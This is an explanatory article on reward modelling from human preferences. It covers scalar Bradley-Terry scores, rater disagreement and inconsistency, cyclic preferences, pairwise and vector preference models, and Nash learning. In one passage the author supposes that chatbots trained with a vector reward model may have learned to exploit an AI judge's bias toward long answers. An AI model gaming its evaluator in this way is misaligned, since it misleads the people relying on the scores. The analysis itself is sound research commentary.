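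The researchers tested both versions on comparisons from Anthropic, which had asked some raters to choose the more helpful and honest answer and others to choose the less harmful one. In the original data, the reward models could infer the instruction from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the instruction, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the other instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

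They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something unsafe. Each pair had one safe answer and one unsafe one. A separate test measured how often each model picked the answer people had found more helpful.

| Model | Training labels | Scored the unsafe answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
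| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions instead of the average. All the improvement in safety came from this change. Without it, the distributional models ranked the unsafe answer higher more often than the ordinary model did.

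Caution makes sense when people object to an answer because it is dangerous, but it penalises every answer that divides raters. In the example with three groups, the lowest utilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Given these utilities, a cautious model would choose C, even though C has the lowest average and loses to both A and B.

The distributions are more useful as a warning that a dataset contains hidden context. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. For the mean-and-spread model, the share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with both. For the ten-level model, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two kinds of label lowered the share in both models, as expected. But the two models gave very different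 figures for the same labels, so a developer can't use a single figure to measure how much hidden context a dataset contains.

A wide distribution also doesn't show what caused it. The raters may have different tastes or different instructions, or each may be changing their mind.

### A score for each rater

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can model raters individually. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person their own weights on a shared list of features. Rater h's score for answer A to prompt x is

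r_h(x, A) = w_h1 × φ₁(x, A) + … + w_hd × φ_d(x, A)

The network learns the features φ from all the raters' choices, so they don't have to explain their criteria. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts each rater's choices from that rater's scores. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes few comparisons.

Each person still has a scalar reward. If the features are accuracy, brevity and warmth, Ana's weights would be 1, 0 and 0, Ben's 0, 1 and 0, and Chloe's 0, 0 and 1. Giving each answer a separate score for each rater reproduces all nine votes, while a shared score does no better than a coin flip.

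Barreto and colleagues give an example in which 51% of users prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another. A chatbot that gives everyone the more popular answer disappoints 49% of them. A chatbot tailored to each user's taste could satisfy them all, but only if the split comes from disagreement between users. If every user picks the first answer at random 51% of the time, tailoring doesn't help.

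The improvement from personal scores can measure disagreement between raters. Suppose half the raters choose A over B 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A shared score predicts 50%, for a log-loss of 0.69. Personal scores reduce the loss to 0.33, and the remaining 0.33 is noise that no model could predict. If every rater chose A 50% of the time, the loss would be 0.69 with either kind of score.

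The developer has to measure the improvement on new choices. Even then, the measurement may be too low if each person made only a few choices or if the features leave out something people disagree about.

The researchers tested the method with Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, on about 61,000 comparisons from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They report that personal weights clearly beat the alternatives or matched them, depending on how much disagreement the training data contained. UltraFeedback doesn't identify its raters, so in one set of experiments the researchers used artificial raters based on features supplied with the dataset. Those experiments test whether the method can find disagreement that researchers have built in, but they don't measure how much real people disagree.

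For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Adapting AI safety models to each person's judgements significantly improved the models' predictions. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But these and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. A developer who wants to model individual raters therefore needs their past choices, because demographic traits are weak predictors.

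### Raters who change their answers

Personal scores work well only if each rater's answers are fairly stable. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that raters often have no genuine opinion to report, compared the ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and found that 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. A check in the appendix applied the same cut-offs to a larger pool of PRISM pairs and found that 54.9% were inconsistent.

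Many of the differences counted in these figures are reasonable. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer, and people may well rate different answers differently. In PluriHarms, the two requests weren't equally harmful in four of the seven prompt pairs. The researchers' classification implies that about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies in PluriHarms went in the direction they expected.

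The best evidence that raters disagree with themselves comes from 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave different ratings to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases were non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real opinion, and that in another 14 the rater constructed a preference on the spot. For example, someone who gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

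The researchers chose these cases because the ratings differed, so the cases don't show how often people's ratings are unstable. Some of the differences may also come from earlier parts of the conversation. One person scored the same polite reply to a thank-you 100 one time and 50 another, but may have been rating the advice that came before it.

Wording affected the PluriHarms ratings too. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. On average, people rated the first version 15 points higher. A single score can represent that average difference because the two requests are different texts, though it may be a bad thing for a reward model to learn.

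The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The filter didn't use repeated questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of their ratings

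The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But a careful rater can easily have a high ratio. Someone who gives 10 to the mild prompts in every theme and 90 to the serious ones has a ratio of about 1, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. The ratio falls to 0 for a rater who gives 90 to every prompt about crime and 10 to every prompt about privacy, without distinguishing between mild and serious requests. This matters because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful.

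Ghafouri and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They compared draws from all the raters with draws from only the half who had lower ratios. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) changed label, and another 11 (7.3%) changed with only the half who had higher ratios. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at 18.6%, though 17 and 11 together are 18.7% of 150.

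The raters with lower ratios also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Many of the prompts were borderline by design, so a shift of that size could easily move some of them across the threshold of 50. On a more ordinary set of prompts, filtering would probably change fewer labels.

The raters the filter removed were more permissive, but the evidence doesn't show whether they were careless or sincerely thought that many of the prompts were harmless. Personal traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably didn't remove one demographic group, but people with the same background can hold different views. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would help to answer it. If the permissive raters gave the same ratings again, removing them would discard real opinions.

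### Telling the causes apart

Disagreement between raters, noise and individual cycles can all produce the same pooled percentages. Many datasets have only one pair of answers per prompt and one judgement per pair, which makes the three impossible to separate. They would look different if each rater answered some questions twice and compared all three pairs in a set of three answers:

| Cause of the misfit | Same rater, same pair again | Same rater, all three pairs, twice | Different raters, same pair |
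|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Same choice | No cycle | Choices differ |
| Noise | Choice sometimes changes | Occasional cycles, rarely repeated | Choices sometimes differ |
| Individual cycles | Same choice | Same cycle both times | Choices may agree or differ |

Asking raters the same question twice shows how accurately any model could predict their choices. Under the true-and-error model that Birnbaum applied to gambles, raters who contradict their earlier choice 18% of the time have an error rate of 10%, so a perfect model of each rater would predict 90% of choices. If a shared score predicts 70% and personal scores predict 90%, disagreement between raters accounts for the whole 20-point gap. If personal scores reached only 80%, disagreement would account for 10 points, and the other 10 would have some other cause, such as missing features, too little data or cyclic preferences.

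Researchers can tell whether cycles are responsible only from complete triples, in which the same rater compares all three pairs of three options. Each pair needs a separate question, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. The rater also has to answer each question twice, for a total of six comparisons, because mistakes rarely produce the same cycle both times. Researchers can then use the true-and-error model to estimate how many of the cycles are real.

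Repeating questions needn't cost much. For a project with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items in between, so that raters don't just remember their answers. For more important datasets, they recommend repeating 20% to 30% of the items after a week or two. Comparing raters' consistency over short and long gaps would also help to distinguish careless mistakes from opinions that change over time.

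Asking raters the same question again can't show whether they understand the task differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Both would choose consistently, and a model that fits separate scores for each rater would treat their different readings of the word as different preferences. A developer could check by asking both raters which answer is more informative and which is more comforting. If they agree on both questions, a clearer instruction might remove the disagreement.

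## Reward models that score pairs of answers

A developer who believes that preferences contain cycles has to give up the single score. Researchers have built several replacements and report better results with most of them, but these improvements aren't necessarily evidence of cycles. A model may also improve because it reads two answers side by side, because it learns regularities in labels that another AI model produced, or because of a change to the network unrelated to how people choose.

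### Several attributes, still one score

Some reward models score each attribute separately and then combine the scores. ArmoRM, a 2024 model, rates an answer on dimensions such as helpfulness and harmlessness and adds up the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. PrefPalette learns weights for each online community, since communities may differ in how much they value empathy or directness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that models like ArmoRM typically need raters to judge each attribute separately.

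Take the three answers that Ana, Ben and Chloe compared. Suppose that a medical question puts weights of 0.7 on accuracy, 0.1 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, and that a request for a birthday message puts weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on them:

| Answer | Accuracy, brevity, warmth | Medical question | Birthday message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 6 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| B | 6, 9, 3 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | 4.5 | 7.8 |

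The order changes with the prompt, but each answer to a given prompt has one number, whatever the other answer is. These models are therefore alternative-based and can't represent a cycle. They could represent one only if the weights also depended on the other answer.

### Reading both answers together

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both answers as a single input and predicts which answer people prefer. Since it doesn't have to give either answer its own score, it can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles.

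The number of runs needed for a ranking grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, so the 16 answers in the earlier example needed 120. The order of the two answers in the input also affects the prediction. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues say that the output remains highly asymmetric. Running every pair in both orders and averaging would remove the effect, but the 16 answers would then need 240 runs.

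*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out an advantage of pairwise models that holds even when preferences contain no cycles. Bradley-Terry scores can shift when some pairs appear more often in the data, even if nobody's preferences change. A pairwise model can learn how people choose in each pair directly, regardless of the other pairs. In practice, it will still be less accurate on kinds of answers that were rare in training.

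Reading both answers can also help a model spot mistakes. If one answer to a sum is 412 and the other is 421, at least one must be wrong, and the model can look for the step where they diverge. The translators who worked side by side noticed more errors for a similar reason. Seeing both answers would make a pairwise model more accurate even if every rater's preferences fitted a score perfectly. A developer could then turn the model's predictions into scores by averaging each answer's results against a fixed set of other answers.

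### A vector for each answer

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model to represent cycles without the cost of reading every pair. The network reads each answer separately, as a scalar reward model does, but returns a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single number. In the simplest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), and the model compares them with the formula

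s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A, B))

Swapping the answers changes only the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry. The two probabilities for a pair therefore add up to 100%, whichever answer comes first.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where the second number is 1 for every answer and the first is the answer's score. The formula then becomes r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), the difference between the scores.

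When the second number can vary, the model can represent a cycle. Place three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

| Answer | Vector |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) are all 0.87, so the model predicts that people will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each about 70% of the time. If people really choose this way, the vector model's average log-loss is 0.61. The best scalar model predicts 50% for every pair and has a log-loss of 0.69.

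For vectors of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from the first answer's vector to the second's. If all the vectors lie within half a circle, the answers have a consistent order from one end of the arc to the other, so cycles appear only when no half circle contains them all.

The full model gives each answer several pairs of numbers and adds up the results, weighted according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any pattern of preferences among a finite set of answers if it uses enough numbers and no choice is completely certain. Ranking 16 answers still takes only 16 runs of the network and 120 quick multiplications.

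The network never processes two answers together, so any advantage over the Bradley-Terry model must come from something else, though not necessarily from cycles. In the spelling example, the corrected answer beats the misspelt one 98% of the time, while both are close to even against a rival. The vectors (0, −0.1) for the corrected answer, (38.9, 0) for the misspelt one and (1, 0) for the rival give the corrected answer a 98% chance of beating the misspelt one and a 52% chance of beating the rival, and the misspelt one a 50% chance of beating the rival. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these figures, even though they contain no cycle.

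### Cycles made from ratings

Zhang and colleagues had to construct cyclic preferences to test the model on them. They started with UltraFeedback, in which an AI model had rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers in which A was rated higher than B on one criterion, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on a third. They then recorded A as preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Leaving out each criterion in turn gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each.

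The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets. The Bradley-Terry model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Three of these four results are close to the best that any single score can do, although Zhang and colleagues liken the model's performance to random guessing. If the preferences are A over B, B over C and C over A, a score can get at most two of the three right, or 67%.

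These results show that the network can learn a cycle, but not that raters have cyclic preferences. Each answer has its own numerical rating on each of four criteria, so comparing answers by the same criterion every time, or by the same average of all four, can't produce a cycle. The cycles appear only because the researchers changed the criterion from pair to pair without including it in the prompt. If they had included it, a scalar reward model could have matched every comparison.

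### Results on ordinary comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons from the public Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model favours the better of two answers. Starting from the small Gemma 2B, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 74.9% and the best vector model averaged 82.3%. With Meta's larger Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 90.6% and 91.9%.

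The gain for the small model looks impressive, but it shrank when another group repeated the comparison. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained every model again from scratch. Their figures include a third model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

| Starting model and research group | Bradley-Terry | Best vector model | Hybrid |
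|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Zhang | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| Gemma 2B, Huang | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Huang | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |

For Gemma, the vector model's lead over Bradley-Terry fell from 7.4 points to 1.2, mainly because the Bradley-Terry model did better the second time. Most of the original lead was therefore probably due to a weak baseline.

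The remaining gains are no larger than the effects of technical choices. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 versions of their model for each starting model, varying the number of dimensions, the prompt-dependent weights and whether every vector had length 1. The averages for Llama ranged from 90.2% to 91.9%, and three versions did worse than Bradley-Terry. Reporting the version that scored best on the test also slightly overstates the vector model's accuracy.

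RewardBench can't show an advantage from representing cyclic preferences, because it tests each pair separately and a single score can rank any one pair correctly. Better results on RewardBench must therefore come from learning the order of answers more accurately, which a better scalar model could also do. Neither group reports separate results for comparisons labelled by people.

Zhang and colleagues then used the models to train a chatbot. In each round, the chatbot wrote several answers to a prompt, and the preference model compared every answer with the others. Training made the chatbot more likely to write answers that did well on average. Averaging reduces the pairwise preferences to one number per answer again, but that number depends on what the chatbot currently writes.

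The researchers tested the chatbots on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares their answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds, chatbots trained with the vector model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But they also wrote longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. After a standard correction for length, their win rates were lower in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture the value of thorough answers, but it is equally possible that their model taught the chatbots to exploit the judge's preference for long ones.

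### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a remainder

The hybrid model of Huang and colleagues compares two answers by adding a difference in scores to a comparison of vectors:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (comparison of A's and B's vectors)

The first part can only produce a ranking, and Huang and colleagues intend the second to capture cycles. They base this on a theorem from game theory that any skew-symmetric comparison can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. An answer's score in the transitive part is its average log-odds against all the answers, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

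We can apply this to three answers where people choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 60%. If we count each answer's comparison with itself as zero, the average log-odds are 0.50 for A, 0 for B and −0.50 for C.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −1.00 | 0.60 |

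The remainder favours A over B, B over C, and C over A by the same amount, which is a cycle, even though the majority preferences have none (most people choose A over both B and C, and B over C). The name "cyclic part" is therefore misleading. For three answers, the cyclic part is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry product rule holds, so a large one may mean only that the Bradley-Terry formula fits badly. Majority preferences form a cycle only if the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh the differences in scores.

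Huang and colleagues don't estimate how large the cyclic part of human preferences is, and it would be hard to do so with their model. The theorem requires the vectors to average to zero, but in the Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so some answers did better than others against the typical vector. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may have captured part of the ranking.

The clearest reason to add a score is that it allows one answer to beat all the others even when those others form a cycle. In the simplest vector model, an answer beats every vector in the half circle on one side of it and loses to those in the other half. Three answers that form a cycle can't all fit inside one half circle, so no fourth answer can beat them all. In the hybrid model, the fourth answer can have a higher score. If it scores 2, the others score 0, and the vectors can shift the result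 by at most 1, it beats each of the others at least 73% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested this on sets of four answers from UltraFeedback, again made by switching criteria, in which three answers formed a cycle and the fourth was preferred to all three. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to pick the winner, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid learned the winner faster than a vector model with four numbers per answer, and a vector model with only two numbers per answer never learned the cycle. A single score could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

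The differences were small on ordinary data. RewardBench 2 gives a reward model four answers and, in most categories, tests whether it ranks the correct one first. With Gemma, the hybrid's best average was 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the vector model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama, the hybrid scored 71.0% and the other two both scored 70.1%. Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties category, where questions have several equally good answers. The Llama hybrid scored 74.5% there and Bradley-Terry 73.5%, but that is a difference of only one question out of 102.

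Their chatbot experiments give a more direct hint about the value of the cyclic part, because the researchers could change its weight. In round t of training, they compared answers using

(1 + λ/√t) × transitive part + (1 − λ/√t) × cyclic part

Their preferred setting was λ = 1, which doubles the weight of the transitive part in the first round and drops the cyclic part. In the third and last round, the transitive part has 1.58 times its normal weight and the cyclic part has 0.42 times. With the Llama preference model, this schedule gave a length-corrected win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval. Giving both parts their normal weight throughout gave 40.6%, and λ = −1, which favours the cyclic part, gave 38.7%.

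Huang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of learning the general ranking before the finer details. But relying mostly on the single score gave the best results over these three rounds. A Bradley-Terry model used in the same way reached 40.6%, equal to the hybrid with normal weights. With the Gemma preference model, the hybrid did have a clear lead, at 43.0% against 40.1%, and the schedule raised its result to 44.8%.

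An AI model judged all these contests too. As a check, one person judged 500 of the pairs and agreed with the AI on 88% of them. That supports using the AI to judge single pairs, but it can't show whether the person's choices would have formed cycles.

### What to do when every answer loses to another

If preferences form a cycle, a chatbot still has to give some answer. Munos and colleagues propose choosing a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each possible answer, by its performance against its toughest opponent:

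π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P(π preferred to π′) is the chance that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. We can treat this as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred answer. If both choose π*, neither can do better by switching, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. The method is therefore called Nash learning from human feedback.

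In the cycle with win rates of 70%, a chatbot that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C. If it gives each answer a third of the time, then against C it wins 30% of the time with A, 70% with B and 50% with C, which averages 50%. It also averages 50% against A and against B, so no policy beats it more than half the time.

A scalar reward model doesn't lead the chatbot to this mixture. Because the three scores are equal, training leaves the original probabilities unchanged. If the chatbot originally gave A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, it would continue to do so, and a rival that always gave C would win 64% of the time.

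When one answer beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that answer, so it can improve on the Bradley-Terry model even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example with three groups of raters, A won 60% of the votes against each of the other answers, so the Nash policy would choose A, but the Bradley-Terry scores put B first.

Munos and colleagues argue that their method represents diverse preferences better. In one version of their example, 30% of people always prefer A to B, 35% always prefer B to C and 35% always prefer C to A. Each person has no preference within either of the other two pairs. Overall, people choose A over B 65% of the time, and B over C and C over A 67.5% of the time each. The Nash policy gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. A chatbot that maximised the Bradley-Terry score would always give B, and a small change in the group sizes could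 make it always give A instead.

The penalty for drifting from the original chatbot softens this contrast, because the scores are close together: 0.033 for B, 0 for C and −0.033 for A. If the original chatbot was equally likely to give each answer and the penalty's weight is β = 0.1, the trained chatbot gives B 45% of the time, C 32% and A 23%. It would almost always give B only if β were much smaller.

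A random mixture is also a crude response to disagreement. Ana, Ben and Chloe would each get their favourite answer a third of the time, whereas a separate score for each person could give them their favourite every time. Mixing makes more sense when the chatbot can't tell users apart, or when one person's preferences are cyclic.

Finding the Nash policy takes some care, because a chatbot that trains against its current self may go round in circles. If it mostly gives A, training moves it towards C, which beats A, then towards B, and then back to A. Munos and colleagues therefore train it against a blend of its current and original policies, in an algorithm they call Nash-MD. If π is the current policy and π₀ the original, each step calculates

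blend(y) proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × π₀(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) proportional to blend(y) × exp(η × P(y preferred to blend))

where η is the size of the step and τ is the price of drifting. The policy then settles at the equilibrium of the game that includes this price. With suitable steps, its Kullback-Leibler divergence from that equilibrium shrinks at least in proportion to 1/T after T steps.

Munos and colleagues tried the method on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. They tested six settings of Nash-MD against an ordinary RLHF model. The judge preferred the best setting to the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, and the worst only 28.4%. Nash-MD used a learned preference model and RLHF used a learned reward model, so the researchers say the experiment wasn't meant to prove either method superior.

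The judge's verdicts do include a cycle. It preferred one of the other variants to RLHF, RLHF to a version trained by self-play, and the self-play version to that variant, each about 51% of the time. Margins that small may well be noise, and the judge was a language model rather than a person.

Maximising the average score and maximising the chance of winning can favour different chatbots, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one chatbot always writes answers that score 3. Another writes answers that score 0 four times out of five and 20 the rest of the time, for an average of 4. The second has the higher average score, but people prefer the first chatbot's answer 76% of the time. A developer who maximises the chance of winning is therefore pursuing a different goal, and not always a better one. If the answers that score 20 were life-saving advice, the average might be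 the better goal.

### A chain of preferred answers

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. In their alternative, the chatbot starts with one answer and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. The chance of moving from x to y is

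P(x → y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x and can be the log-odds. This is a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the present state. After enough steps, the probability of each answer settles at a fixed value, and these values form the new policy.

In the 70% cycle, suppose the original policy gives all three answers equally often. A chain at A then moves to C 63% of the time, stays at A 26% of the time and moves to B 11% of the time. In the long run, the chain visits each answer equally often, so it gives the same policy as Nash learning.

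Koriyama and Liang's main results concern preferences that a single score can almost represent. They measure the gap by the largest error in the best approximation of U(x, y) by a sum f(y) + g(x). When this error is zero, their method, Nash learning and RLHF all give the same policy. When it is small, the first step of the chain and the first step of a natural algorithm for Nash learning both nearly match RLHF with a score equal to each answer's average preference. From the second step onwards, both algorithms make nearly the same correction for what the score leaves out. These results suggest that two rounds of training may capture most of the benefit of using pairwise preferences.

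The 75%, 75% and 60% example gives a sense of how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the original chatbot gives all three answers equally often, the price of drifting is 1, and both pairwise methods use the log-odds:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Nash learning | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Markov chain | 50% | 27% | 23% |

In this example, the Bradley-Terry predictions are off by about 13 points for each pair, but the resulting policies differ by at most 5 points. How much developers would gain from pairwise methods depends on how far human judgements depart from a single score, which can't be determined from the theorem.

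### Whether a score needs to do more than rank

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and colleagues (2024) defend the single score. They argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency, and doesn't have to reproduce how often people choose one answer over another. The Bradley-Terry model can have this property, but so can simpler methods, such as a classifier trained to separate winning answers from losing ones without comparing them in pairs.

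This defence works well when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers. Doubling or cubing every score changes the predicted percentages but leaves the same answer with the highest score. A cycle among the other answers doesn't affect the choice either, provided one answer beats all the rest and has the highest score.

The defence is weaker for the last stage of RLHF, which also depends on the gaps between scores. Cubing scores of 1 and 2 keeps their order but widens the gap from 1 to 7. If the original chatbot gave both answers equally often and the penalty for drifting from it has a weight of 1, the trained chatbot should give the better answer about 1,100 times as often as the other, instead of 2.7 times.

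Order consistency also assumes that a right order exists and that training will find it. In the example with three groups of raters, majority vote gives a right order, but fitting the Bradley-Terry formula puts the wrong answer first. In the 70% cycle, there is no right order, because whichever answer a score puts first, people will choose one of the others over it 70% of the time. A pairwise model can represent the cycle accurately, but no single answer it could pick would avoid this problem.
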